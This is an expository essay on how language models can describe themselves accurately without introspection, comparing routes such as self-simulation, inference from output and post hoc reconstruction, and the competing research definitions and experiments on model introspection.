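# How Language Models Can Report on Themselves Accurately Without Introspection

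## How a language model can come to describe itself correctly

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. People ask such a model why it gave a particular answer, how sure it is, and what it prefers. The reply is a self-report, meaning a statement a model makes about its own behaviour, reasons or internal states. Many self-reports are false. The true ones raise a less obvious problem, because a model can describe itself correctly without inspecting anything inside itself. It can run the same computation again, infer its state from text it has already written, or come up with a plausible reason after the fact, as people often do.

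Each of these is a route, meaning a causal process by which a self-report comes to be accurate. The route matters because it determines when self-reports will stop being accurate. For example, a model that gives plausible reasons for its behavior will be right as long as its real reasons are the usual ones, but it will be wrong in the unusual cases that people would want to know about.

### From text to the next token

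Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or parts of words. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "highest", which splits into "high" and "est". The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Early models had a dozen layers, and some open models often used in research on self-reports have 64.

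In each layer, attention updates the list of numbers at each position using the lists at other positions, so "bank" near "river" ends up with different numbers from "bank" near "money". A small network then reworks each position's list separately. In models that generate text, attention only gives a token information from the tokens before it.

After the last layer, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. One run from input text to those probabilities is a forward pass. The numbers the network computes along the way are its activations, or internal states. Activations depend on the input text, unlike the network's parameters, which are numbers set during training that stay the same from one conversation to the next.

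A separate step, sampling, picks the next token from the probabilities, usually with some chance involved. A setting called temperature controls how much. If the network gives token i the score z_i, then at temperature T its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

If two candidate tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one has a 73% chance of being chosen at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5, and 62% at 2. The chosen token joins the text and another forward pass begins, repeating until the reply ends.

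In each layer, attention uses two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value. Later tokens are compared with the key and receive the content in the value when the match is good. Systems cache the keys and values of all past tokens to avoid reprocessing the whole text for every new token. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) explains that at each step, the network processes only the new token, adds its key and value to the cache, and computes attention over everything in the cache.

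The cache saves time without changing the result. Attention runs only backwards, so the keys and values at position 50 depend only on the first 50 tokens and the parameters. If the cache is discarded and the model processes the same text again, it computes the same keys and values, apart from rounding differences. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) formalizes this by treating the cache as an exact internal state of the system, meaning a summary of all past input that is sufficient to compute what comes next.

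The network therefore processes later tokens using numbers it computed at the earlier words, including anything it worked out there and never wrote down. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) builds an experiment on this fact. One of its prompts explains the fact to the model using a count that goes back to the writer Janus. Information can move up through layers or across positions in any order, so there are C(m+n, n) paths over m layers and n positions. That is 10 paths for 3 layers and 2 positions, and about 3.5 × 10^18 for 60 layers and 20 positions. Earlier states can therefore influence later text in a great many ways, but the count doesn't establish that they influence any given self-report.

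Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, a practice called chain of thought. The model samples these steps as ordinary output tokens, which are then fed back in as input, so anything the words reveal about the model is also available to any other reader.

In pretraining, the network predicts the next token over a huge body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. Fine-tuning then continues the process on a smaller set of selected examples, such as conversations or a few thousand choices between flats. Such training can give a model a disposition, ready-made sentences about itself, or both, and the sentences may not agree with the disposition.

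### A true sentence about flats

Suppose a model picks one flat from each of ten pairs on a buyer's behalf. The listings give five attributes: ceiling height, floor area, daylight, quiet, and how walkable the neighbourhood is. Someone then asks what drove the choices, and the model correctly answers that it gave ceiling height great weight.

What makes it correct is a matter of arithmetic. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, who ran a real experiment of this kind with trained preferences, use a standard scoring rule. Scale each attribute to run from 0 to 1, multiply it by a weight, and add up:

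U = w_1·x_1 + w_2·x_2 + … + w_5·x_5

The model chooses the flat with the higher total. For simplicity, let's say ceiling height has weight 80, floor area 20 and everything else zero. Flat A has a high ceiling (0.9) and little floor area (0.2), so it totals 76. Flat B has a lower ceiling (0.4) and a lot of floor area (0.9), so it totals 50, and the model chooses A. If the two weights were swapped, A would total 34 and B 80, so the model would choose B. The sentence giving ceiling height a weight of 80 is true if the network chooses as though it used that weight, even if the number 80 appears nowhere inside it. An outsider can check this by fitting weights to a long run of choices.

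The model may have produced the sentence through direct access to the state it describes. While the network processed each pair, something in its activations shifted the result towards the higher ceiling. If the cache holds a trace of that, attention can retrieve it when the question arrives, and later layers can turn it into the words "ceiling height". The report then depends on the state through internal processing, without the model rerunning the comparison or inferring the answer from visible text.

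Language models have some of the mechanisms needed for this. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses concept injection, which means adding the activation pattern of a known concept to a running model and then asking the model about it. Certain attention heads, the units inside a layer that read information from earlier in the text, affect whether the model reports where the injection took place. Removing the part of their signal that came from altered keys and values impaired that report more than removing the rest, in every model and every group of concepts tested. However, an injected pattern is a strong signal, and an ordinary preference, such as one for high ceilings, may leave nothing as easy to detect.

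The model could also reach the sentence by self-simulation, which means producing the behaviour again internally and reporting a property of the result. When asked for its reasons, the network reruns the choice between A and B, changing one feature of A at a time. A loses, 44 to 50, when its ceiling is cut from 0.9 to 0.5, but still wins, 72 to 50, when its floor area is removed. Ceiling height decides the choice, so the model reports ceiling height. The rerun creates a new state that happens to match the one the network was in when it first chose, but the network never reads that original state.

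The model can also use the transcript, which contains all ten of its choices. It chose the flat with the higher ceiling in nine of them, so any reader could conclude that ceilings mattered. This is inference from output, which means working out one's own state from text one has already produced. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, observed Google's Gemini doing something similar with its temperature, a setting the network has no direct access to. In one low-temperature run, the model described its recent replies as consistent and unadventurous, and correctly estimated that the temperature was relatively low. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, check for this kind of inference by showing a second model the same prompt and output and asking it to guess the first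 model's temperature.

The least demanding way for a model to explain its choices is post hoc reconstruction, which means explaining one's behaviour by what would plausibly cause it, without examining the choices themselves. A model trained on many property listings may have learned that buyers usually care about ceiling height, and it can give that as the reason for almost any choice of flat. When the speaker mistakes such an explanation for memory or insight, it is usually called confabulation. Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe how it wrote it. Gemini's account included reading the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. Human poets do this, and they appear often in the training text. Gemini's report was false, but the same method gives a true report whenever the usual reason is also the real one.

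A fifth, similar-looking source is recall of stored facts. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, points out that a model may describe itself accurately as a transformer-based language model simply because its training included that statement. The model recalls the statement without examining its architecture, rerunning anything or reasoning from what is typical. Recall can also produce an accurate report in the example of the flats, if somebody put "you care about ceilings" into the training data. Less obviously, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, note that fine-tuning on choices alone might update what a model has stored about its own preferences, so that it can report them accurately by looking up a fact.

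### Why a correct report leaves the route open

To measure accuracy, an experimenter compares the report with the behaviour. In the flat example, all four routes end in the same sentence, which matches the behaviour, so all four score perfectly. More trials of the same kind don't help. If the model is given a hundred ordinary buyers and a visible record of choices for each, every route will still score well. Singh and colleagues make the same criticism of a well-known injection experiment, arguing that if two explanations hold on exactly the same trials, the score on those trials can't be evidence for one over the other.

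The routes to a correct self-report differ in whether the report would have changed if the process it describes had been different. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) call a report faithful if it matches the behaviour, and grounded if it arises from the process it describes. Faithfulness can be scored by comparing reports with behaviour, but testing for grounding requires changing the process and checking whether the report changes with it. Lindsey adds that the influence has to stay inside the network, because if the state affects the report only through text the model has already sampled, anyone reading that text could have made the same report.

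That suggests a way to proceed. Keep the task fixed, change one thing, and see which routes ought to break.

### One change at a time

In a hypothetical example, a model has learned to choose flats for a hundred buyers, following the weights each buyer gives to five attributes. For 90 of the buyers, ceiling height counts most. The model sees ten of its earlier choices for a buyer, then a new pair of flats. It compares the two without writing down a choice, and names the attribute that counted most. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

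The first change is to hide the earlier choices. Opening a new conversation removes them from view, but it also discards the cache, which direct access would need to read the old weighing. Giving the model a new pair to choose between solves that problem. Plunkett and colleagues do much the same. In a context that contains none of the model's earlier choices, they ask it to make a new decision and report only the weights. The model then weighs the options without its choice appearing in the text, so inference from output can only guess, while the other routes are unaffected.

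The experimenter can instead replace the ten choices with false ones, using a prefill, which is text the experimenter writes and places in the model's turn as if the model had produced it. Suppose the prefilled choices follow floor area for a buyer whose weights favour ceilings. A model that bases its report on this record will confidently report floor area, which is worse than guessing. But language models pick up patterns from examples in the prompt, so ten false choices may also shift the real preference. The experimenter then has to measure the preference again with the false record in place. Otherwise, a report that correctly follows the shift will count as an error.

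Researchers can detect post hoc reconstruction by using unusual preference weights. Plunkett and colleagues draw each weight at random between -100 and +100, so a buyer is as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The plausible answer is then right about one time in five. Inference from output still works if the real choices remain visible, because they reveal a strange preference as clearly as a normal one.

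The last change is awkward because the model must be in a state that a rerun would not reproduce, and the same text and parameters ordinarily give the same activations. The experimenter therefore has to alter the activations directly. While the network weighs the new pair, the experimenter injects a pattern that makes quiet count most for that one weighing, then removes the pattern and asks the question. The visible text is identical to that of an undisturbed run, so a rerun from the text alone would give ceiling height as the answer, as would the old choices and common sense. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues use this kind of timing, though with single concepts such as bread or death instead of preferences. They inject the pattern during the first exchange, remove it, and ask the question while the altered cache is still in place.

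The table gives the accuracies expected if a model used a single route throughout. The numbers are invented for illustration. They assume that the model errs one time in ten when the route provides good information and guesses when it provides none. When the route provides misleading information, the model is assumed to be right only if a slip happens to land on the correct attribute, which occurs about 3% of the time.

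| Change (invented accuracies, in %) | Direct access | Self-simulation | Inference from output | Post hoc reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Hide the earlier choices | 90 | 90 | 20 | 90 |
| Replace them with false ones | 90 | 90 | 3 | 90 |
| Draw the weights at random | 90 | 90 | 90 | 20 |
| Inject a state that a rerun would not reproduce | 90 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

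Hiding the choices alone still leaves post hoc reconstruction at 90, and using random weights alone still leaves inference from output at 90. Combining the two changes lowers both scores to 20, which is why Plunkett and colleagues do both. Recalled text has no column because its score depends entirely on what the model learned in training. If fine-tuning on choices also taught the model a description of its own preferences, recall would score as well as direct access in the first four rows.

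Real results are messier, partly because a model may use different routes on different occasions. A model that simulates half the time and otherwise reads its own record would score 55 with the record hidden, halfway between 90 and 20. So would a model that always had direct but poor access. The drop in score from one row to the next is therefore better evidence of the route than any single score, and it helps to have several rows.

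Direct access and self-simulation are the hardest pair to tell apart, and they have the same number in every row but the last. The match doesn't depend on the invented figures, because rerunning the model on the same text gives the same activations. Reading the old state and building a new copy of it therefore lead to the same answer, however strange the weights are and whatever the experimenter has done to the record. With a new pair of flats the two are even closer, because the model reports on a weighing it has only just done. Comparing the model with an outsider may not separate them either. Singh and colleagues observe that an outsider can't recover a simulated response from the prompt, so self-simulation can also give a model privileged access, which is an advantage in knowing its own states over an outsider with the same evidence.

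Even the last row, which predicts 3% for self-simulation, assumes that the rerun starts from clean material. But a rerun inside the model works from the cache, not the raw text, so if the injection altered the cached description of the flats, the rerun may well reproduce the disturbance. Lindsey's best-known case has this problem. He prefilled a reply with the out-of-place word "bread", and Claude Opus 4.1, a model made by Anthropic, disowned it as an accident. When he injected the concept of bread into the activations just before that word, the model accepted the word as intended. The text was the same both times, so the model can't have got this from reading its output. It might have read an earlier intention out of the cache, or it might have worked out afresh, from an altered cache, what it would have written at that point, and found "bread" quite likely. An experimenter could guard against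 this in the flat example by repeating both listings after the injection ends, which would give a rerun clean text to start from, though the model might not use it.

The other worry is causal bypassing, where an intervention changes both a state and the report about it without the state causing the report. Injecting a pattern for quiet may make the model weigh quiet more heavily and, separately, make it more likely to output the word "quiet" when it answers. The report would then be correct even though the weighing didn't cause it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reduce this risk by asking the model for the concept's number in a freshly shuffled list, so a tendency to say the word isn't enough to produce the right digit. They acknowledge that the injected pattern may persist in the cache and steer the answer from there.

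## What counts as direct access to an internal state

Researchers who test whether a model has direct access to its internal states usually call that access introspection. They define the word differently, so the same behaviour can count as introspection in one paper and as ordinary inference in another, even when everyone agrees on what the model did. To interpret a positive result, readers therefore need to know which other ways of producing an accurate self-report the definition doesn't rule out.

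Most definitions of direct access draw on how people know their own minds. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger. A person knows whether she is hungry without watching her own behaviour, while others have to infer it from her expression, words or physiological measurements. The definitions differ in how much of this privileged access they require of a model.

### The sleeper and the thermometer

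Under Comșa and Shanahan's "lightweight" definition, a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism of the model and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. The definition doesn't require direct access, so the process can take any path, including one that other people can see.

Their two examples show what this definition covers. Gemini's account of how it wrote a poem doesn't count as introspection, because its most plausible source is the many human accounts of writing in the training text. The definition therefore excludes post hoc reconstruction, even when the reason the model gives is correct. If the model would have given the same reason whatever had happened inside it, the report doesn't depend on the internal state. Gemini's correct guess about its own temperature does count, because the temperature setting affected the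 text that Gemini judged. The definition therefore includes inference from output.

Whether self-simulation counts as direct access depends on what the report describes. In the example of the flats, "I give ceiling height a lot of weight" describes a lasting disposition that the model's parameters produce. The same parameters produce the rerun that leads to the report, so the disposition and the report are causally linked. "Ceiling height decided it a moment ago" describes a single event, which plays no part in causing a report that comes from a rerun.

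*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, by Song and colleagues, objects to the lightweight definition with an example. An experimenter takes a sleeping woman's temperature, wakes her, shows her the thermometer and asks whether she has a fever. She looks at it and says yes. Her answer is accurate, and her body temperature caused it through the thermometer. She therefore introspected under the lightweight definition, even though she only read an instrument that the experimenter could have read just as well.

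In their defence, Comșa and Shanahan suggest that a model could do the same reasoning in a monologue the user never sees, which looks more like a person thinking something over. But Song and colleagues point out that an outsider could still prompt the model for a sample of text and judge the sampling temperature from that. Hiding the reasoning therefore doesn't give the model more direct access to its temperature.

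### Doing better than an outsider

The definition Song and colleagues propose instead has the outsider built in. A process counts as introspection if it gives information about an AI's internal states more reliably than a third party with no special knowledge of the situation could manage using the same amount of computation or less. If r stands for reliability and c for computational cost, the model's process P qualifies only if

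r(P) > r(Q) for every process Q open to the outsider with c(Q) ≤ c(P)

The process doesn't have to be perfectly reliable. The amount of computation is what counts, so differences due only to hardware speed are irrelevant. The condition about special knowledge presumably excludes people like the experimenter who set the temperature and therefore already knows it. Song and colleagues also allow an extra restriction to exclude very low-level states, since a shortcut to the value of a single neuron wouldn't intuitively be introspection.

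The sleeper who reads a thermometer does not have direct access, because anyone else could read it just as easily. Inference from output does not count as direct access for the same reason. Neither does post hoc reconstruction. If a model explains its choice of a flat by giving the usual reasons for choosing one, an outsider could give the same explanation, because the outsider knows those reasons as well as the model does.

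Self-simulation is harder to classify. Song and colleagues assume in their discussion of temperature that an outsider can prompt the model. Such an outsider can find out which flat the model would choose by asking it to choose. This takes about as much computation as asking the model to predict its choice, and it produces the actual choice, so self-simulation can't be more reliable. But if the outsider can see the prompt and can't run the model, self-simulation may easily outperform the outsider's prediction. Song and colleagues seem to have this more limited outsider in mind when they cite experiments on self-prediction as evidence of privileged self-access.

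Under this definition, whether a model has direct access to an internal state can depend on what tools outsiders have. Song and colleagues say that a model would be introspecting if it read its temperature from internal configurations that an outsider could only get at with a computationally intensive probe. But someone might train a simple probe, a weighted sum over the activations in one layer, that detects which attribute of a flat the model is weighing. Once the activations have been recorded, applying the probe takes perhaps a few thousand multiplications, compared with billions for a forward pass of a large model. If the probe is as reliable as the model's own report, the report stops counting as introspection, although nothing in the model has changed. One could avoid this by counting the computation used to train the probe, or by treating the probe as special knowledge, but the definition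 doesn't settle either point. The definition is useful for deciding when a model is worth asking, but it is a poor guide to how the model arrived at its answer.

A different outsider appears in the definition from Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*. A model M1 knows a fact F by introspection if it meets two conditions:

1. M1 correctly reports F when asked.
2. A stronger model M2, given M1's training data and the same question, does not report F.

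In their examples, the fact that the second digit of 9 × 4 is 6 isn't introspective, because many models can work it out. "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" probably isn't either, since the model's developers are likely to have put it in the fine-tuning data or the prompt. Whether "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication" is introspective depends on the training data. If the data contained many corrections of the model's arithmetic, another model could read them and reach the same conclusion, but if it contained none, the report might be introspective.

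Binder and colleagues acknowledge that their definition excludes certain sources of knowledge but doesn't specify how the model gets at the fact. It excludes recalled descriptions, because M2 has the same training data and could recall them too. It also excludes post hoc reconstruction, at least in principle, because M2, as the stronger model, should be at least as good at thinking of plausible reasons. Self-simulation qualifies, because M2 has different parameters and can't rerun M1's computation. Binder and colleagues suggest self-simulation as the likely mechanism behind their self-prediction results.

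Lindsey objects that this definition doesn't exclude inference from output. He is right only about text written after the question. If the record of ten flat choices is part of the question, M2 sees it too and can draw the same conclusion. But if M1 writes a few sentences after the question and then draws conclusions from them, M2 never sees those sentences, and M1's report qualifies. Binder and colleagues prevent this in their experiments by having models answer without writing out any reasoning first. They also give M2 examples of M1's behaviour instead of all of M1's training data, and assume that the two are roughly equivalent for this task.

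Lindsey also objects that the definition covers facts about a model, such as what it would do in a given situation, when introspection ought to mean access to its states. He would call knowledge of such facts self-modelling or self-simulation. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) instead formalises introspection as latent reasoning over a model's own policy, the rule that maps its inputs to responses. Self-modelling then counts as introspection, so long as the model doesn't do it by rehearsing its answer in text. The dispute is partly about words, but a model can know its own policy very well without having read any particular state, so a good result on a test of self-modelling can't show whether the model has direct access.

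### The model that says "love"

Lindsey's definition has four criteria: accuracy, grounding, internality and metacognitive representation. A report is accurate if it correctly describes the model's state, and grounded if it would have changed had that state been different. Internality requires the state's influence on the report to stay inside the network.

He explains the need for metacognitive representation with a thought experiment. Someone asks a model what it is thinking about and, at the same moment, stimulates neurons that push it to output the word "love". The model begins with "I am thinking about", a natural way to answer the question, and the push then makes the next word "love".

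The reply seems to meet the other three criteria. It is accurate, at least in that the concept of love is active in the network. It is grounded, because stimulating the neurons for "bread" would have produced "bread". It is also internal, because nothing in the earlier text indicated the word. But the model did not recognize its own state until it finished the sentence, and Lindsey doesn't think that should count as introspective awareness. He therefore requires the report to come from an internal representation of the state itself, something like "a thought about love", and not only from the impulse to say the word.

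This makes his definition narrower than direct access, because the "love" reply is a case of direct access, though a crude one.

Lindsey acknowledges that he doesn't demonstrate metacognitive representations directly. Instead, he tests for them indirectly by asking the model whether it notices any unexpected thoughts. With this question, a push towards "love" is no longer a push towards the right answer, which is "yes". A model that answers "yes" when a concept has been injected and "no" otherwise must have registered something about its state, even if only that the state was unusual in context. The inference is reasonable, but what the model registered could be quite simple. Lindsey suggests a mechanism that responds when activations differ from what is expected in context, and such a mechanism might have no representation of having a thought.

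Of the other routes, post hoc reconstruction fails because it isn't grounded, and inference from output fails because it isn't internal. Self-simulation of a past event isn't grounded in that event either. When the report is about a disposition, self-simulation could be accurate, grounded and internal, but it doesn't count as introspection because Lindsey reserves that word for states.

### First-order and second-order processes

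Singh and colleagues also think that depending on an internal state isn't enough, but they go further than Lindsey about what evidence would be. Their argument starts from the idea that introspection concerns a system's own inner states. A test must therefore use answers that depend on those states and can't be recovered from the input alone. They call this the privileged-access condition. Let t be the text the model is tested on, h(t) the hidden states it produces (another name for activations) and y(t) the correct answer, or label. Mutual information, written I(A; B), measures how much knowing A reduces one's uncertainty about B. The condition is

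I(t; y(t)) is low and I(h(t); y(t)) is high

In words, the text reveals little about the label, while the hidden states reveal a lot.

Taken literally, this condition is impossible for a single fixed network that nobody interferes with. The text and the parameters determine the hidden states, and the hidden states determine the label, so anyone who knew the parameters could compute the label from the text, and the two quantities would be equal. Singh and colleagues say the information in the hidden states is about how the text interacts with the parameters. The condition then makes sense for an observer who doesn't know the parameters.

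For example, suppose a model is equally likely to prefer high ceilings or low ones, and the text states which of two flats has the higher ceiling. An observer who doesn't know the preference learns nothing from the text about which flat the model will choose, so the text carries 0 bits of information about the choice. The hidden states that determine the choice carry 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two flats. Once the observer learns the preference, the text also carries 1 bit, and the hidden states no longer have an advantage. Concept injection meets the condition more simply, because the experimenter decides whether to alter the activations and keeps the prompt the same either way.

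The next premise is that a language model performs all its computation over hidden states. Answering a question that depends on hidden states may therefore take only an ordinary forward pass. Singh and colleagues compare this with sentiment analysis. A model labels a text as positive or negative by reading out its hidden states, and nobody concludes that it is introspecting on its representation of sentiment. They argue that if a label defined over hidden states looks special, it is only because people can't read those states, and the model may be doing nothing unusual. They conclude that privileged access is necessary for introspection but not sufficient.

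Singh and colleagues think the missing piece is a second-order process, which they define as a computation whose input is a representation of another computation in the same system. For example, a second-order process might assess how well the model made a first-order judgment, such as whether a review is negative. Taking an earlier result as input isn't enough, because every layer of a network does that with the layer before it. The second process has to represent what the first one is doing, and they look for signs that the two are separable.

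In people, three signs suggest that monitoring a task is distinct from doing it. First, two people can be equally accurate at a task while one person's confidence tracks her accuracy far better than the other's. Second, disturbing certain prefrontal brain regions can make people's confidence less accurate without making their answers worse. Third, a first-order failure, in the task itself, gives a wrong answer, while a second-order failure, in monitoring the task, can give a right answer with the wrong degree of confidence. Anosognosia, in which patients are unaware of their own disability, is an extreme example of second-order failure.

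Their last premise is that behaviour alone can't establish such a process, because a claim of introspection is a claim about mechanism. Researchers would need to show that a model's behaviour and its reports about that behaviour can vary independently, or find an intervention that disrupts the representation behind the reports without disrupting anything else. Without such evidence, success on these tests shows only that the model can read out its hidden states.

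The sentiment analogy shows only that reading hidden states isn't sufficient for introspection. Anyone can tell that a scathing film review is negative, so the sentiment label fails the privileged-access condition. The disputed question is whether reading hidden states that an outsider couldn't predict is sufficient. Lindsey's "love" case is better suited to that question, because the prompt gives no clue to the word and the reply still doesn't look much like introspection.

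The analogy would be more informative if an experimenter injected a pattern for positive sentiment while the model read the scathing review, then asked one question about the review and another about how the model was representing it. If the model answers "positive" to both, it may be using the same readout each time, in which case its true statement about itself is no more introspective than its false statement about the review. If it says that the review is negative but that it is representing the review as positive, it has distinguished the review's sentiment from its own representation of it, which ordinary sentiment analysis never requires. Singh and colleagues would still want evidence about the mechanism. But researchers can observe two of their three signs of second-order processing in people, the differences in confidence and the characteristic errors, from behaviour alone, so it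 seems too strong to say that behaviour can't count for much here.

People who accept a weaker notion can reply that separability has little to do with why anyone wants self-reports. Song and colleagues value introspection because it could let people learn what is going on in a model without relying on external evaluators. A report that depends on a state nobody else can easily measure is useful whether or not a separate circuit produced it. The mutual information I(h(t); y(t)) can be high without any second-order process, and that may be enough for this purpose. The reply shows that such reports can be useful, but it doesn't support the claim that a model monitors its own thoughts, which is the claim Singh and colleagues are attacking.

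### Inner sense, interpretation and mistaken identity

One could also reply that human introspection might not meet the stronger standard either. Singh and colleagues sort philosophical accounts of introspection into two families. One treats introspection as an inner sense that represents one's own mental states through a mechanism distinct from the thinking it monitors. They cite David Armstrong's *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968) as an example. On this view, direct access through a separate second-order mechanism is real introspection, and the other routes only imitate it.

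The other family of accounts treats self-knowledge as indirect. On some of these accounts, people answer questions about their attitudes without examining their minds at all. Peter Carruthers, in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), holds instead that people learn about their own states through the same inferential processes they use to interpret others. On his view, a model that reads its ten choices of flat and concludes that it cares about ceilings is doing the same general kind of thing as a person who works out her own preferences.

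Comșa and Shanahan say their definition belongs with accounts of this second kind, although they take no position on which kind is true of people. They suggest that in a person the process might, for example, involve rationalising recent conduct after the fact, simulating likely future actions, or talking to oneself about the situation. Those are close to post hoc reconstruction, self-simulation and inference from output. If an account like Carruthers's is right, anyone who refuses to call these routes introspection in a model would have to refuse the word to people too. Singh and colleagues answer that the inferential notion is easy to satisfy and isn't what makes claims about introspective models interesting. That seems right if the purpose is to tell the routes apart, because a definition that counts them all as introspection doesn't distinguish them.

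Zakharova (2025), in *Missing the Subject*, raises an objection that applies specifically to inference from output. She draws on the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker, who thought that people can be wrong about whether they are hungry but can't notice hunger through introspection and then wonder, as he put it, "Someone is hungry all right, but is it me?" Philosophers call this immunity to error through misidentification. A model that infers its temperature from a paragraph about elephants lacks this immunity. If another model had written the paragraph, the first model could make the same inference and mistake the other model's temperature for its own.

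If the experimenter showed the sleeper a thermometer reading from the patient in the next bed, she could make the same mistake and report a fever she didn't have. Comșa and Shanahan point out that one model can continue another's conversation history as if it were its own, so a report based on that history may describe a different system. They reduce this risk by asking for the text and the report in a single response. This makes it more likely that the model wrote the text it is judging, but it still bases its judgement on information that would apply equally well to another author.

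Direct access is less prone to misidentification under normal conditions, because the activations the model reads are its own, but it isn't immune. Gareth Evans imagined a person whose brain receives signals from somebody else's body, so that she is wrong about whose limbs are moving. Researchers can do something comparable to a language model by copying activations from one run into another. The model might then report a state from the earlier run as if it belonged to the current one. Evans would say that the person isn't really sensing her own body, and one could similarly say that the model isn't really accessing its own current state. Causing this error in direct access requires intervening on the activations, whereas a model that infers its states from its output can be misled by swapping the text.

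*Missing the Subject* also criticizes a related definition by the philosophers François Kammerer and Keith Frankish, who say a system introspects when it represents its current mental states and can use that information to control what it does. Zakharova objects that a smart heating system also monitors its own states, adjusts itself and reports to its owner's phone. Kammerer and Frankish can answer that a thermostat has no mental states to represent, but she replies that the monitoring mechanism could be identical in a system that does have them. Kammerer and Frankish do, however, exclude a scientist who works out her own mental states from behavioural data. By that standard, Gemini's temperature report shouldn't count as introspection, even though Comșa and Shanahan present their position as consistent with Kammerer and Frankish's.

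Her most sweeping argument is that current models have no persistent subject that could introspect, because only a written record links one turn of a conversation to the next. If she is right, even direct access isn't introspection. But that would still leave open how a correct report came about, since a system without a self could have a mechanism that reads its activations.

The table shows how the definitions treat each route when the report is accurate. The last row is for the strong sense of introspection that Singh and colleagues defend.

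| Definition | Direct access | Self-simulation | Inference from output | Post hoc reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comșa and Shanahan | Yes | Yes for a lasting disposition, no for a past event | Yes | No |
| Binder and colleagues | Yes, if the stronger model can't report the same fact | Yes | Only if the other model doesn't see the text | No |
| Song and colleagues | Yes, unless an outsider has an equally cheap and reliable method | No if the outsider can run the model, otherwise possibly | No | No |
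| Lindsey | Only with a metacognitive representation | No | No | No |
| Singh and colleagues | Only through a separable second-order process | No | No | No |

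## Rerunning the computation to predict its result

The definitions of introspection disagree on whether self-simulation counts. This matters because the best-known evidence that models have privileged access to themselves may come from self-simulation. A person does something similar when she imagines a job offer to find out what she would say.

Binder and colleagues illustrate the idea with the unfinished sentence "Near the summits of Mount". They ask the model what the second character of its response would be if it were told to complete the sentence. In their sketch, the network first internally computes "Fuji", the word it would have written, and later layers then find its second letter, "u". The model outputs only "u".

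If M(P) is the model's response to prompt P and g is the property in question, the right answer is g(M(P)). The network has to produce M(P) and then apply g in one forward pass, so if it only arrives at "Fuji" in its last few layers, it has no layers left to work out the letter. Applying g is also harder than it looks, because "Fuji" may be a single token, in which case the network can't read its spelling from the token and must have learned it.

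A model that is allowed to write out a chain of thought can also rerun the task in text. It writes "Near the summits of Mount Fuji", reads the last word back and answers "u". The answer then comes from text that anyone could read, so the model is inferring it from output. Researchers who want to study how models rerun the task without writing it out therefore tell the model to answer immediately.

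Even a model that always simulates itself will sometimes be wrong, because the rerun starts from slightly different text. The plain prompt contains only the unfinished sentence, while the question adds "suppose you were asked" and a request for a letter. The network's parameters are the same, but the added text may lead it to "Everest" instead.

### Llama on Llama, GPT-4o on Llama

Binder and colleagues studied four models: GPT-4o, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI, and Llama 70B from Meta. Before any training, the models were poor at predicting themselves. GPT-4o was right 32.6% of the time, and the models generally did about as well as they would have by always giving the most common answer to each type of question. This was partly because they declined about half of the hypothetical questions, and each refusal counted as an error.

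The researchers then fine-tuned each model on roughly 30,000 questions about its own behaviour. To find the right answers, they gave the model the plain prompt in a separate conversation at temperature 0, recorded its response and worked out the property in question. The training prompts came from six datasets, including Wikipedia sentences to complete, lists of countries to continue and multiple-choice science questions. The researchers tested the models on six datasets they hadn't trained on. The properties stayed the same, so a model that had practised predicting the second character of a Wikipedia completion might now have to predict the second character of the next animal in a list. Other questions asked whether a number would be even, or whether the model would choose the more short-sighted of two options.

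After training, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting its own behaviour on the new datasets rose to 49.4%. This alone is little evidence of how it made the predictions, because a model and an outsider could both learn from 30,000 examples that the model tends to repeat the last item in a list. So Binder and colleagues also trained models to predict each other, using the same examples. Llama predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, after training on Llama's behaviour, reached 31.8%, despite being the more capable model overall. Llama was also worse at predicting GPT-4o (36.6%) than GPT-4o was at predicting itself (49.4%), so neither model was simply the better predictor.

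More training data didn't close the gap. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 training examples, slightly above the 31.8% in the main comparison but still 13 points short of Llama's own score. GPT-3.5 was the exception, with an advantage over outsiders of only 0.8 points.

One detail of the set-up may have favoured self-prediction. Both models in each pair were given the same wording, so GPT-4o was asked what "you" would say even when the correct answer was what Llama would say. Binder and colleagues expected tens of thousands of examples to overcome any confusion, and say that early experiments supported this. Naming the target model in both conditions would still have been cleaner.

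In a second experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour after training the model to predict it. They fine-tuned the self-trained model on 1,000 responses by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These examples contained only prompts and responses, with no hypothetical questions. The fine-tuning also changed GPT-4o's responses to other prompts. Where its responses had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

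This experiment guards against recall better than the first one did. The model had seen about 30,000 descriptions of its old behaviour and none of its new behaviour, so if it were relying on recall, it should have tended to predict the old behaviour. However, its 35.4% accuracy is well below the 49.4% it had reached before, and Binder and colleagues noticed that training on more of Claude's responses made the model lose the ability to predict itself.

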